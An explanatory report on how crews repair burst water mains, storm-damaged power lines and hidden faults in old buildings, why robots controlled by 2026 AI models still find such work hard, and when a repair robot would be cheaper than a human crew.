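Four materials make up 90% of the network: PVC plastic (29%), ductile iron (27%), cast iron (23%) and asbestos cement (11%). Cast iron breaks most often, at 28.6 breaks per 100 miles a year compared with 2.9 for PVC, and accounts for nearly three-fifths of all breaks. Some of the difference is due to age, since 86% of cast-iron mains are over 50 years old and PVC came into use only in the 1970s. Another reason to treat the comparison with some caution is that the PVC pipe industry's trade association supported the 2018 edition of the research, according to *Study*, a news report in Water Finance & Management.

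A third of all mains are over 50 years old, and mains fail at an average age of 53. A crew can't predict from age alone what it will find. Ductile iron breaks more than six times as often in highly corrosive soil as in mildly corrosive soil, and Barfuss reports that most utilities have limited records of which materials they installed decades ago.

### Repairing a burst main

The *Water Main Repair Trainers Manual* from the City of Saskatoon, Canada, describes a crew of a supervisor, two labourers, an excavator operator and two truck drivers. One labourer works in the hole while the other stays at the top to pass down tools and keep watch.

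The first sign of a broken water main may be water on the street, a sinkhole or a change in pressure, according to *The Steps of a Watermain Repair* by the City of Yorkton, Canada. Water can surface some distance from the break, so the crew has to work out where the break probably is before digging.

The crew also has to find out what else is buried there. In the US, it calls 811 to have gas, power and other lines marked. *Excavation and Repair of Water Mains and Services* (Smorol, 2018), a guide for water systems in New York, gives the normal wait as two working days, with a faster response in an emergency. The Environmental Finance Center Network recommends using the wait to gather tools. Even after lines are marked, workers in Saskatoon must dig by hand within about two feet of them, and if they find an unmarked line, they stop until somebody has identified it.

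Before digging, the crew parks its trucks between the traffic and the work area, sets out cones and signs, and decides which valves to close. Closing them too early is risky, because pressure inside the main keeps dirty water out. The City of Flint, Michigan, therefore tells crews in its *Emergency Repair of Water Mains SOP* (2018) to repair the pipe under pressure if they can. Otherwise, they should wait until they have exposed the pipe to shut off the water. A violent break may force them to shut it off at once, after mud has already entered the pipe. Some valves don't work or aren't where the map shows them, and Flint asks crews to record both problems.

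The crew then saws through the asphalt and the excavator digs. In Yorkton the pipe lies 8 to 15 feet down, and up to 8 feet of the ground above it may be frozen in winter. Nobody in Saskatoon may enter a trench deeper than four feet until the crew has installed shoring, temporary walls that hold back the soil. The excavator lowers these on a short chain to stop them swinging. Under the manual, frozen soil doesn't count as safe, even though it can look solid. In a separate procedure for repairing the pipes that connect buildings to the main, the City of Saskatoon also tells labourers to watch the trench walls throughout and call out anyone in danger.

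The hole that crews dig to repair a broken water main is "generally wet", according to *Disinfecting and Flushing Main Repairs and Connections* (Satterfield, 2018), a construction standard from the water utility in Omaha, Nebraska. Crews there dig 16 to 18 inches below the pipe, pump out the water and build a low bank of soil around the edge to keep more from running in.

The labourer in the hole clears the last of the soil with a narrow shovel, washes the pipe and scrapes it clean on both sides of the break. The crew can't see how far the corrosion extends, or choose between a clamp and a new section of pipe, until this is done. Bhardwaj's *Repairing Distribution Line Breaks* recommends finding the right size of clamp by measuring around the pipe and dividing by 3.14. A circumference of 28.3 inches means a diameter of about 9 inches. The nominal size on a map isn't enough, because two pipes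 with the same nominal size can have different outside diameters.

A clamp is enough in most cases. The labourer spreads lubricant over its gasket, fits the two pieces around the pipe with the bolts underneath, and checks that the gasket has no folds. The labourer then tightens each bolt with a torque wrench to the manufacturer's recommended 75 to 80 foot-pounds. Metal pipe also needs a sacrificial anode, a 36-pound block of metal that corrodes in place of the pipe. To attach it, the labourer files a patch of the pipe to bare metal, welds a wire to the patch with a small explosive charge, and tugs gently on the wire to check that the weld has held.

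If the corrosion is too severe for a clamp, the labourer cuts out the damaged section, starting at the bottom so that the water drains. The new section is half an inch shorter, which makes it easier to fit, and couplers join it to the old pipe at each end. The cutting tool depends on the pipe's material. Workers cutting asbestos cement also have to wear breathing protection and keep the pipe wet to limit dust.

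The disinfection needed after a repair depends on whether the main lost pressure. If it never did, the Connecticut Department of Public Health requires only that the crew swab or spray the repair area and the inside of the clamp with a 1% chlorine solution. If dirt may have entered, Flint's crews also fill the pipe with heavily chlorinated water, but the city's instructions for this are inconsistent. A summary table sets a dose that water with 100 milligrams of chlorine per litre would reach in one minute, while the description of the method requires three hours at the same strength. The crew would have to consult the trade standard cited in the procedure.

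The crew then flushes the pipe by running water through it at 3 feet per second until three times the pipe's volume has passed. For a section *L* feet long, this takes

$$t = \frac{3L}{3} = L \text{ seconds}$$

so 600 feet of pipe needs ten minutes, whatever its diameter. Somebody has to open the valve slowly, because a sudden surge can break the main again, and then check the repair for leaks and listen at the hydrant for signs of another break. Flint's crews measure the chlorine and, after the worst breaks, keep the main out of service until a laboratory has found no coliform bacteria, which are a sign of contamination.

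Finally, the crew fills the hole in six-inch layers and compacts each one. The crew uses a hand-held machine near the pipe because the excavator's heavy tamper must stay at least three feet above the pipe. In Saskatoon, a different crew repaves the street.

| Step | What workers must sense | What they handle | What varies from site to site | What happens if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the leak | Surface water, sinkholes, changes in pressure | Very little | How far the water travels before it surfaces | The crew digs in the wrong place |
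| Mark other lines | Buried gas, power, sewer and telecom lines | Locating equipment, probing rod, shovel | Number and depth of lines, accuracy of maps | The excavator hits a gas pipe or live cable |
| Control traffic | Approaching vehicles | Cones, signs, trucks | Road layout, amount of traffic | A vehicle hits a worker |
| Close valves | Water pressure, whether a valve is turning | Long valve keys | Where the valves are and whether they work | Dirty water enters, or more homes than necessary lose supply |
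| Dig | Depth, nearby lines, people near the bucket | Saw, excavator, shovels | Soil, frost, depth of the pipe | The bucket hits a line, the main or a worker |
| Shore the trench | Movement in the walls | Heavy panels hanging from a chain | Soil, size of the hole | The trench collapses on a worker |
| Pump it dry | Water level below the pipe | Pump, rope, hoses | Groundwater, rain, size of the leak | Muddy water enters the main |
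| Clean and measure | Cracks, corrosion, circumference | Scraper, hose, measuring tape | Material, diameter and condition of the pipe | The clamp doesn't fit, or weak pipe stays in place |
| Fit a clamp or new section | Folds in the gasket, gaps, tightness of bolts | Slippery gaskets, bolts, saws, pipe | Shape of the break, room to work | The repair leaks or the old pipe cracks |
| Disinfect | Chlorine strength, time elapsed | Chlorine solution, swabs, hydrants | How much dirt entered, length of pipe | Bacteria survive, or customers receive too much chlorine |
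| Test | Leaks, cloudiness, chlorine, bacteria | Hydrants, sample bottles | Type of break | Unsafe water reaches customers |
| Backfill and repave | Firmness and depth of each layer | Gravel, soil, tampers, asphalt | Type of soil and road surface | The street sinks or the pipe loses its support |

The written procedures leave much of this to the crew. City of Flint staff must use their "best judgment" because some breaks fit none of the four types in the procedure. Saskatoon uses its procedures mainly for training, and workers take only a checklist of critical steps to the site.

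### A power line after a storm

Suppose a branch has fallen on an overhead line and a street has lost power. The repair has about five steps:

1. Find the fault. Reports come from customers, remote monitoring and inspections from the air, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's source of employment data. The reports narrow down the area, but the crew still has to find the damage and test the equipment to establish the cause.
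2. Make the line safe. A fallen wire may still be live. The crew either disconnects the damaged section or works on it live with insulated tools.
3. Reach the damage. Workers usually go up in a truck-mounted bucket, but they sometimes have to climb the pole with heavy tools.
4. Repair it. The crew cuts the branch away and then splices the broken wire or strings a new one. If the pole has snapped, a truck with an auger digs a hole and a crane sets a new pole in it.
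5. Restore the power. The crew checks that everyone is clear and switches the line back on. If the street is still dark, there is a second fault to find.

The bureau's list of typical duties includes stringing cable and climbing poles, but it leaves out how much harder storms make this work. Crews may have to splice a line in wind and rain, with a tree across the access road, and work long hours for several days in a row.

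A fault on an overhead power line, unlike a burst main, is often visible from the ground, and workers have to dig only if a pole is down. But a mistake can kill a worker immediately, by electrocution or a fall, and endanger others, so workers depend on one another to know which wires are live.

### A dead circuit or a hidden leak in an old building

Old buildings are hard to repair largely because their pipes and wires are behind finished walls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* describes new buildings as often easier to work on, because the wiring is more accessible during construction.

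Finding an electrical fault is partly a matter of logic. Suppose one cable feeds eight outlets in turn, a single break has cut the power, and the last outlet is dead. The break could be in any of eight stretches of cable. An electrician can measure the voltage at the fourth outlet. If it's live, the break is further along, and if it's dead, the break is in the first four stretches. Each test halves the possibilities, so three are enough:

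$$\log_2 8 = 3$$

The method works only if the electrician knows the order in which the cable reaches the outlets. In a building that several owners have rewired, the wiring diagram may be wrong or missing, and the electrician may have to trace the cable first. The electrician then switches off the power, checks that the cable is dead, opens the wall, replaces the damaged part and tests the circuit again. Opening the wall in the wrong place means making a second hole, and a loose connection left behind can start a fire.

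A hidden leak may first appear as a stain on a ceiling, but water can run along a beam before it drips, so the leak may not be directly above the stain. To find it, a plumber can shut off one section of pipe at a time and check whether its pressure falls. Once the wall is open, the pipe may turn out to be copper, steel or plastic, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, and each material needs different tools and joints. The plumber may have to make the joint in a tight space, sometimes with a torch, before testing the pressure again and closing the wall. A slow leak from the new joint may go unnoticed until another stain appears.

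General maintenance workers do the simpler repairs in many buildings and call in an electrician or plumber for the rest. They may fix a switch, a tap and a door in the same day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *General Maintenance and Repair Workers* also lists ordering parts, estimating costs for clients and keeping records among their duties.

### How many people do this work

The bureau's latest figures cover four of the main repair occupations.

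| Occupation | Jobs in the US | Median annual pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General maintenance and repair workers | 1,621,800 (2025) | $49,590 |
| Electricians | 821,000 (2025) | $63,190 |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 504,500 (2024) | $63,800 |
| Power-line installers and repairers | 127,400 (2024) | $95,320 |

Together these four occupations have about 3.1 million jobs, or roughly 2% of the 155.5 million employees the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counted in the whole economy. The share is approximate because the table includes self-employed people and the national total doesn't. Without the self-employed, the number of electricians falls to 757,220.

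More than half of the 3.1 million are general maintenance workers, who earn slightly less than the median American worker's $50,980. Power-line workers earn almost twice that median, but there are far fewer of them.

The total is only a rough guide to the size of the repair workforce. It includes many electricians and plumbers who spend much of their time installing new systems, and the four occupations leave out most of the crew at a burst main, including the excavator operator, the truck drivers and the labourer in the hole.

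## Why do robots find this work hard?

Repair work is hard for robots because crews work in places that weren't set up for machines, partly by touch, on parts that bend or have rusted solid, and from maps that may be wrong. Unusual problems are also common, and there are few recordings of how workers solve them. Even a robot that does every step fairly well will fail at most jobs with many steps. Better AI models are already reducing some of these difficulties, but solving others will require tougher hardware or finding out what is under the street.

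### What robots could do in February 2026

Rivière and Denain placed 14 tasks on a scale of five readiness levels in their review for Epoch AI.

| Level | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC case, inserting small objects, cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out the trash |
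| Validated in lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work within a limited area or scope | Delivering food, transporting a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking warehouse items, navigating underwater |

Navigation was the most advanced ability, and companies already relied on it for inspection. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors rarely matter in navigation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A navigating robot also doesn't have to control how hard it presses on things, and what it learns in simulation carries over better to the real world.

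None of the 14 tasks is a repair. The closest to an electrician's work is connecting the cables inside a PC case so that the computer starts normally. No robot had attempted the whole task. In one experiment, a robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without failing, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs. The sockets were easy to reach in both cases, but inside a PC case the robot would have to fit its hand into a tight space, work with a poor view and thread the cable past other parts.

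Robots were also unreliable at precise work. Physical Intelligence tested its robots on a set of "Olympic" tasks, including opening a door with a key, and they succeeded about 52% of the time on average. The robot was about five times slower than a person at using the key. The company had collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of the tasks, and it showed the robot opening only the two locks in its demonstrations.

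Rivière and Denain consider that last gap, the lack of transfer, the main bottleneck. Transfer is a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. In most demonstrations, developers had adjusted the robot for one task in one setting, which is good enough for a warehouse but not for repairs in the street.

### What newer models have changed

Transfer has improved considerably since February, thanks to general-purpose AI models that control robots directly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to eight robots, from a single arm to a humanoid. Without training specific to these robots or demonstrations of the tasks, the model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials.

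It did much worse at tasks that resemble repair. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one of the arms, and a mobile robot it controlled completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials. All 11 attempts to insert a plug failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is better at controlling robots than GPT-6 Astra. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

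Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot tests, also found large gains on precision tasks since September, after a year without measurable progress. But on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best LLM still completes only one in ten, and each success takes about half an hour.

The February review is therefore out of date on transfer, at least for simple handling. Its ranking of tasks has held up better, since robots are still much more reliable at moving rigid objects than at tasks that need precise contact. The joint team's plug test came before GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model might not fail all 11 times.

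### Cramped and changing places

A robot in a factory usually has a clear view and room to move, but a trench or the space behind a boiler may offer neither. The joint research team found that GPT-6 Astra's success depended heavily on what its cameras could see. In one task, a one-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, but its wrist camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and the robot dropped the flower beside it. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until its camera had a view of the vase, then inserted the flower. A plumber might use a mirror in the same way, but a second robot arm takes up much more room.

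Repair sites also change while the robot is working. Water rises in the hole, soil slips from the walls, and people walk past. 量子位 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra takes about 10 seconds to compute each set of movements, and that the arms can't make fine adjustments during that time. The delay is down from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, but a trench wall can collapse in much less than 10 seconds.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, also notes that a model like Astra is far too large to run on a computer inside the robot. The robot would probably need a smaller model of its own in case it lost its internet connection, which could happen often in basements and underground chambers.

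Battery life also limits robots. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots run for two hours on a battery. Wheeled robots can last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough or sloping ground. Repairing a water main can take a crew most of a day, which is longer than a four-legged robot's battery lasts, but a power cable from the truck would solve this problem at many sites.

### Working by touch

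A labourer fitting a clamp in a muddy hole can feel when the gasket is folded or a bolt is about to strip. The robots in XDOF's test had no sense of touch and relied on cameras. A lamp lets a camera see in the dark, but it doesn't help much in muddy water or on the far side of a pipe.

Some of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes show what can go wrong without a sense of touch. In a simulation, the joint research team had the model hang mugs on pegs. It treated one mug as hung because the handle overlapped with a peg in the camera image, but the handle wasn't around the peg and the mug ended up on the table. When the model tried to pick the mug up again, it closed the robot's fingers and incorrectly inferred that they had made contact.

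Robots can do more without touch than many experts expected. The roboticist who devised the "Olympic" tasks had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only vision, after training on more video demonstrations, he told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). This is strong evidence that touch is unnecessary for some delicate work. But vision can replace touch only where the camera can see the work, so the result applies better to a socket on an open wall than to a clamp under water.

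### Parts that bend and parts that stick

Ropes and T-shirts are harder for a robot to handle than a cup because they change shape with every pull, so the robot can't as easily predict where to grip them or how they will move. As 量子位 explains, the robot has to keep working out where the corners and folds are, and a slightly misplaced grip can undo the previous steps. Cables and rubber gaskets cause the same kind of problem in repair work. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with the T-shirt and tying a knot suggests that better models can overcome some of this difficulty without new hardware.

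Corroded parts are difficult because they stick. A new bolt turns with a known amount of force, but a rusted one may need several times as much, and may then come loose or snap. A worker feels how the bolt responds and decides whether to push harder, apply heat or cut it off. Robot tests mostly involve objects such as mugs, towels and blocks, so they provide little direct evidence of how a robot would handle a rusted bolt.

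In a prototype test without demonstrations, the joint research team found that GPT-6 Astra struggled to work out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms operate. Old water networks are full of valves that would be unfamiliar to a robot.

### Wrong records of buried lines

Digging is dangerous partly because nobody knows exactly what is in the ground. The Common Ground Alliance, an association of utilities, construction firms and government agencies, collects reports of damage to buried lines in the US and Canada. It analysed more than 221,000 reports for 2025, according to Compact Equipment's *Common Ground Alliance Publishes New Damage Reporting Data*. Water and sewer work, which includes laying new pipes, caused 27% of the damage to gas lines.

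A robot could prevent some of this damage to buried lines because it can have the lines marked before every dig and always keep a safe distance from them. Compact Equipment's *CGA Releases 2024 DIRT Report Findings, Highlights Need for Industry Improvements* lists the leading causes of damage in 2024. In 25% of cases, nobody had called 811 to have the lines marked, and in another 16%, the excavator came too close to a line after the crew had checked the marks.

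Other causes would mislead a robot as easily as a person. Locators, the workers who trace and mark buried lines, failed to mark the line in 12% of cases and marked it in the wrong place in 9%.

The share of damage caused by bad records is harder to determine. GPRS's *New Report Highlights the Cost of Inaccurate Utility Data* attributes 94% of locating-related damage in 2022 to incomplete or inaccurate data. But GPRS sells locating services, and its 94% includes 67 percentage points for locators' errors, 10 for incorrect maps or records, and 3 for forgotten lines. Washington UTC's *2025 End of Year Dirt Analysis Report* (2026) covers 2,706 damage reports from Washington State. Only 52 of them, about 2%, list incorrect records or maps as the reason for a missing mark, while 373 list a locator's error.

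These figures probably understate the problem, because they include a wrong map only if somebody hits something, and crews find many errors safely by digging carefully. Emanuel Paris told Congress that records of underground utilities are often inaccurate or incomplete, and that more accurate maps would help locators work faster and make fewer errors.

A crew can work with an inaccurate map of buried utilities because it treats the map as a guess and digs by hand near marked lines. To do the same, a robot would have to recognise a strip of dirty plastic in wet clay as a gas pipe before the shovel went through it. Buildings have no equivalent of 811, the US number people call to have buried utility lines marked before they dig.

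### Rare problems and little data

Individually rare problems can affect most jobs if there are enough of them. Suppose a repair can run into any of 100 complications, such as a valve that turns the wrong way or a tree root around the pipe. Each one affects 1% of jobs, independently of the others. The share of jobs with at least one complication is then

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

In an example with invented numbers, a robot that could do only the standard repair would finish about 37% of jobs by itself. Robots already at work show a similar pattern. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months, and Rivière and Denain report that many unusual situations still required a person to take over by remote control.

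Rare complications also give robots few examples to learn from. The average utility in Barfuss's survey, with about 56 breaks a year, would see each of these complications roughly once every two years. Robots commonly learn to handle objects from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time. For a messier version, the success rate was only 40% with 3,000 demonstrations. No single utility could collect that many examples of one rare complication.

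All the utilities in the US and Canada together would see each complication about 2,600 times a year. That might be enough to train a robot, but only if crews recorded what they did in a form it could learn from. Training LLMs was easier to start because people had already written down much of what the models needed to learn.

Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which people won't buy a robot until it is useful, but making it useful requires data from robots in use. Self-driving cars avoided this problem because people already had a reason to drive the cars, and their driving produced the data. The same could work for excavators, which operators already drive all day. It wouldn't work for the manual work labourers do in the hole unless somebody found a way to record their hand movements.

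Simulation is one way around the shortage of training data. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that was trained entirely in simulation and then tested on a real robot it had never controlled. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials of simple tasks (lifting objects and lining up blocks), while the same model without that training failed all 30. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an article from the chip company NVIDIA, describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. A corroded valve would be harder to simulate accurately, because its behaviour depends on decades of damage that nobody has measured.

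### Thirty steps in a row

The risk of failure that builds up over the four steps of tightening a pipe clamp is much greater over a whole repair. For *n* independent steps, each with a probability *p* of success, the robot's chance of completing the job is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

If a repair takes 30 steps and a robot has a 99% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the whole job is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. With a 95% chance at each step, it would complete only 21% of jobs. To complete 95% of jobs, it would need to succeed at about 99.8% of steps. Thirty steps is a modest estimate for a burst main, since the repair has about a dozen stages and most of them involve several actions. In practice, failures are not fully independent, because a badly corroded pipe makes several steps of the same job harder. Failures would therefore be concentrated in fewer jobs, and the robot would complete somewhat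 more jobs than the formula predicts.

The result changes greatly if the robot can notice and correct its errors. Let *c* be the share of failed steps where the robot notices the failure and can still put it right, and suppose it then tries once more with the same chance of success. The probability of getting through a step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

For a robot with 95% reliability per step, this gives:

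| Share of failures the robot can notice and retry | Chance of getting through a step | Chance of completing 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 21% |
| Half | 97.4% | 45% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 70% |
| All | 99.75% | 93% |

A robot that always caught its mistakes would thus do better at 95% reliability than one that never caught them at 99%.

Current models benefit from extra attempts, at least in simulation. When researchers gave GPT-6 Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps on a set of manipulation tasks called RoboDojo, its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%. The model had received demonstrations of most of the tasks beforehand. The researchers could not rely on extra attempts in the same way on real robots, because of safety limits, wear on the machine and the time each attempt takes.

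Noticing an error is often the first difficulty. In one simulated task, GPT-6 Astra moved four eggs into a holder and reported that they were all in place, but the task counted as a failure. Errors in repair work are sometimes easier to notice, because some checks don't depend on how the result looks. A pressure test can reveal a leaking joint, and a meter shows whether a cable is live.

Correcting the error can be harder. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) tested robot models on failures that had occurred naturally during earlier attempts, and every model lost more than half of its performance. The models could often adjust a movement that had gone slightly wrong, but they were much worse at recovering once the failure had changed the state of the task. Some errors cannot be undone. In the joint team's tests, GPT-6 Astra knocked over a cup and could set it upright, but it could not get the spilled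 liquid back. Similarly, a robot that saws through the wrong pipe cannot undo the cut.

Retrying may also work less well in repair than the formula assumes. A bolt that has rusted in place probably won't turn on the second try either. The joint team found that successful recoveries usually involved a change of strategy, as when GPT-6 Astra failed to pick up a pair of glasses and then approached them from the side.

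Developers can also have one model supervise another. In the joint team's simulations, a specialised robot model succeeded at 7% of tasks by itself and at 26% when GPT-6 Astra reviewed its movements four at a time. But Anthropic found that supervision reduced performance overall, even though newer models were better at recognising when a robot's next action would fail. The strongest models helped only on tasks that the robot's own model couldn't do alone.

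### Moravec's paradox

AI can check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem but has trouble inserting a plug. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. His observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice how difficult it is. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, humans are still bad at abstract thought, which is why it feels hard and why engineers can match it more easily than perception and movement.

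Schaal's exposure index uses a version of this idea. If evolution has had a long time to perfect a skill, nearly all healthy people should be about equally good at it, while ability should vary more in recent skills such as mathematics. Schaal therefore treats large differences between people as a sign that a task will be easier for AI.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, disputes both the observation and its explanation. It argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find neither kind very interesting, so they concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. This choice alone would make the paradox appear true.

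The article also argues that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. It may depend on the much older abilities that Moravec contrasted it with, which would explain why early reasoning programs worked in chess but failed on open-ended problems. The paradox has already failed as a forecast in computer vision, which people used to cite as an example of it until AI's ability to recognise objects improved suddenly around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that advance predate Moravec's book.

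The paradox is an especially poor guide to repair, because repair is hard for people too. Few people could replace a section of water main without training, though almost anyone can pick up a mug. Muddy water and inaccurate maps are better reasons to expect robots to find repair hard, and they don't depend on any theory of evolution.

### Which obstacles could better models remove?

Most of the evidence here concerns the robots of 2026 more than repair itself. Their weaknesses may not last. Computer vision has overcome some of its own, and until November no model could unfold the T-shirt. But some obstacles would remain even if the models controlling the robots were perfect.

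| Obstacle | What better models could do | What else a robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, cramped sites | Handle new objects without new training, and react faster | Arms and cameras that fit the space, a power supply |
| Working by touch | Rely on vision where the view is clear | Durable touch sensors where it isn't |
| Flexible or stuck parts | Follow a cable's changing shape, change method when a bolt won't turn | Enough strength, and tools that survive mud and water |
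| Wrong or missing records | Notice when the map and the site disagree | A survey, or careful digging |
| Rare problems, little data | Reason from general knowledge and simulation | Recordings of real repairs |
| Many steps in a row | Notice and correct more errors | Equipment that limits the damage from errors nobody can undo |

AI models can help most with transfer, rare problems and long jobs, so sceptics about robots should be most cautious in these areas. Rivière and Denain called transfer the main bottleneck in February, and by October one general-purpose model could control eight different robots. If that progress continues, a robot may not need thousands of demonstrations of each fault, because it could work out a solution as an experienced plumber does with an unfamiliar boiler.

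Hardware is a separate problem. A better model can help a robot make better use of the cameras it already has, as Physical Intelligence's robots did with the key, but it can't let a camera see through mud or a weak arm apply 80 foot-pounds to a bolt. Engineers know how to build strong machines and waterproof ones, but a hand for repair work also has to be small and sensitive enough to find a fold in a gasket.

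Wrong or missing records would hinder any worker, human or robot, because reasoning can't reveal where an unrecorded pipe is. Crews find it by digging, and a robot that could dig as carefully and recognise what it uncovered could manage with the same bad map. Until robots can do this, better records would probably help robots more than they help people, who are used to improvising. Improving the records means surveying the streets or having crews correct the map each time they open a hole.

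## When is a robot cheaper than a repair crew?

A robot that costs less per visit than a repair crew can still cost more overall, because when it fails, the owner pays for the attempt, anything the robot broke, and then the crew. How much an owner can afford to spend on a robot therefore depends on how often it fails, how much harm a failure does, and how many suitable jobs come up in a year.

### The break-even condition

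Suppose a crew visit costs *C* and always fixes the fault. A robot's attempt costs *R* and succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempt fails, it adds damage *D*, and the owner sends a crew after all. The robot is cheaper on average if

$$R + (1-p)(C + D) < C$$

which rearranges to

$$R < pC - (1-p)D$$

The first term on the right is the average saving on crew visits, and the second is the average cost of damage. If a crew visit costs $2,000 and each failure causes $5,000 in damage (both figures are illustrative), a robot that succeeds 80% of the time has to cost less than $600 per attempt. Raising the success rate to 95% nearly triples that limit, to $1,650. Below about 71%, which is *D*/(*C* + *D*), the robot isn't worth using even if it is free.

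The table gives the highest worthwhile cost per attempt for other levels of damage.

| Chance of success | No damage | $5,000 damage | $20,000 damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1,600 | $600 | Not worth using even if free |
| 95% | $1,900 | $1,650 | $900 |
| 99% | $1,980 | $1,930 | $1,780 |

The "no damage" column roughly fits inspection, because a robot that fails to photograph a pipe usually leaves the pipe as it was. A robot that cuts into a pipe can flood a basement. If the robot could detect that a job was beyond it and stop in time in half of its failures, the average damage per failure would fall to $2,500, and the limit at an 80% success rate would rise from $600 to $1,100.

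Crews make mistakes too, and *C* should include the cost of those mistakes. A robot can also cost more when the repair is expensive. Barfuss's figures imply that repairing a water main break costs about $10,000. If a failed attempt still causes $5,000 of damage, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time could cost up to $7,000 per attempt. But for that amount it would have to replace the whole visit, including the excavator and the six people around it.

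### What one attempt costs

The cost of an attempt has a part that the owner spreads over the year's jobs and a part that recurs every time:

$$R = \frac{K/L + M}{N} + T + S + H$$

*K* is the robot's purchase price, *L* its life in years, *M* its yearly upkeep and *N* the number of jobs it does per year. *T* is transport to the site, *S* is setup there, and *H* is the supervisor's pay.

Published figures for the cost of robots vary widely because they include different costs. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich (2026) traces the lowest figure to a study by the consultancy Roland Berger, which leaves out the cost of buying or leasing the machine. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots for warehouses and factories, gives a more complete figure in a securities filing. It expects its next robot to cost about $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. That comes to $40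 an hour for one shift of 2,000 hours a year and $20 for two shifts. The robot is cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour only if it runs more than about 2,700 hours a year.

This is a company's estimate for its own product, and it assumes that an hour of the robot's work is worth an hour of a person's. Minevich also cites JPMorgan's estimate that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids. In that case, each robot would have to run about 5,300 hours a year, or nearly 15 hours every day.

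Few repair robots could be that busy. If one costs the same $80,000 a year to own and maintain, and each job adds $500 for transport, set-up and supervision, we can compare its total cost per job with the break-even limits of $1,650 and $600.

| Jobs per year | Cost per attempt | Worthwhile at 95% success? | Worthwhile at 80% success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2,100 | No | No |
| 100 | $1,300 | Yes | No |
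| 250 (one per working day) | $820 | Yes | No |
| 800 | $600 | Yes | Breaks even |

At 95% the owner needs about 70 jobs a year. At 80% it needs 800, which is more than three every working day.

A company would struggle to find even 70 repairs a year for a specialised robot. If it has 500 repairs a year, split evenly among ten kinds, a robot that can do one kind gets only 50. Each attempt then costs $2,100, more than the crew, even if the robot never fails. The company could serve a larger area to find more repairs of the same kind, but it would pay more for transport. Demand is also uneven, with more work than one robot can do after a storm or a hard frost, and quiet months when the company pays for an idle robot.

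Set-up also makes robots less economical for repair than for factory work. A factory pays once to fit a robot into its production line, but a repair robot needs some set-up at every site, because somebody has to get it into the hole or the basement and make the area safe.

A versatile robot would ease both problems. Sartor and colleagues note that robots able to generalise across tasks would be cheaper to deploy and useful for more kinds of work. In the formula, *N* rises and *S* falls, so improving robots' ability to generalise could matter more to the economics of repair than cheaper hardware.

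### Why automating most of the steps can save little

Robots will probably be able to do some steps of a repair well before others, so crews and robots would share jobs for a time. Suppose a repair takes a crew eight hours, two for driving and six for twelve half-hour steps, and a robot can do nine of the steps. If the crew's three steps all come at the end, the crew can arrive later and save 4.5 hours. If they are spread through the job, as shoring a trench, fitting a clamp and testing the water would be, the crew has to wait or make several trips, and saves almost nothing. Automating the remaining three steps would then save the rest of the crew's time, including the two hours of driving.

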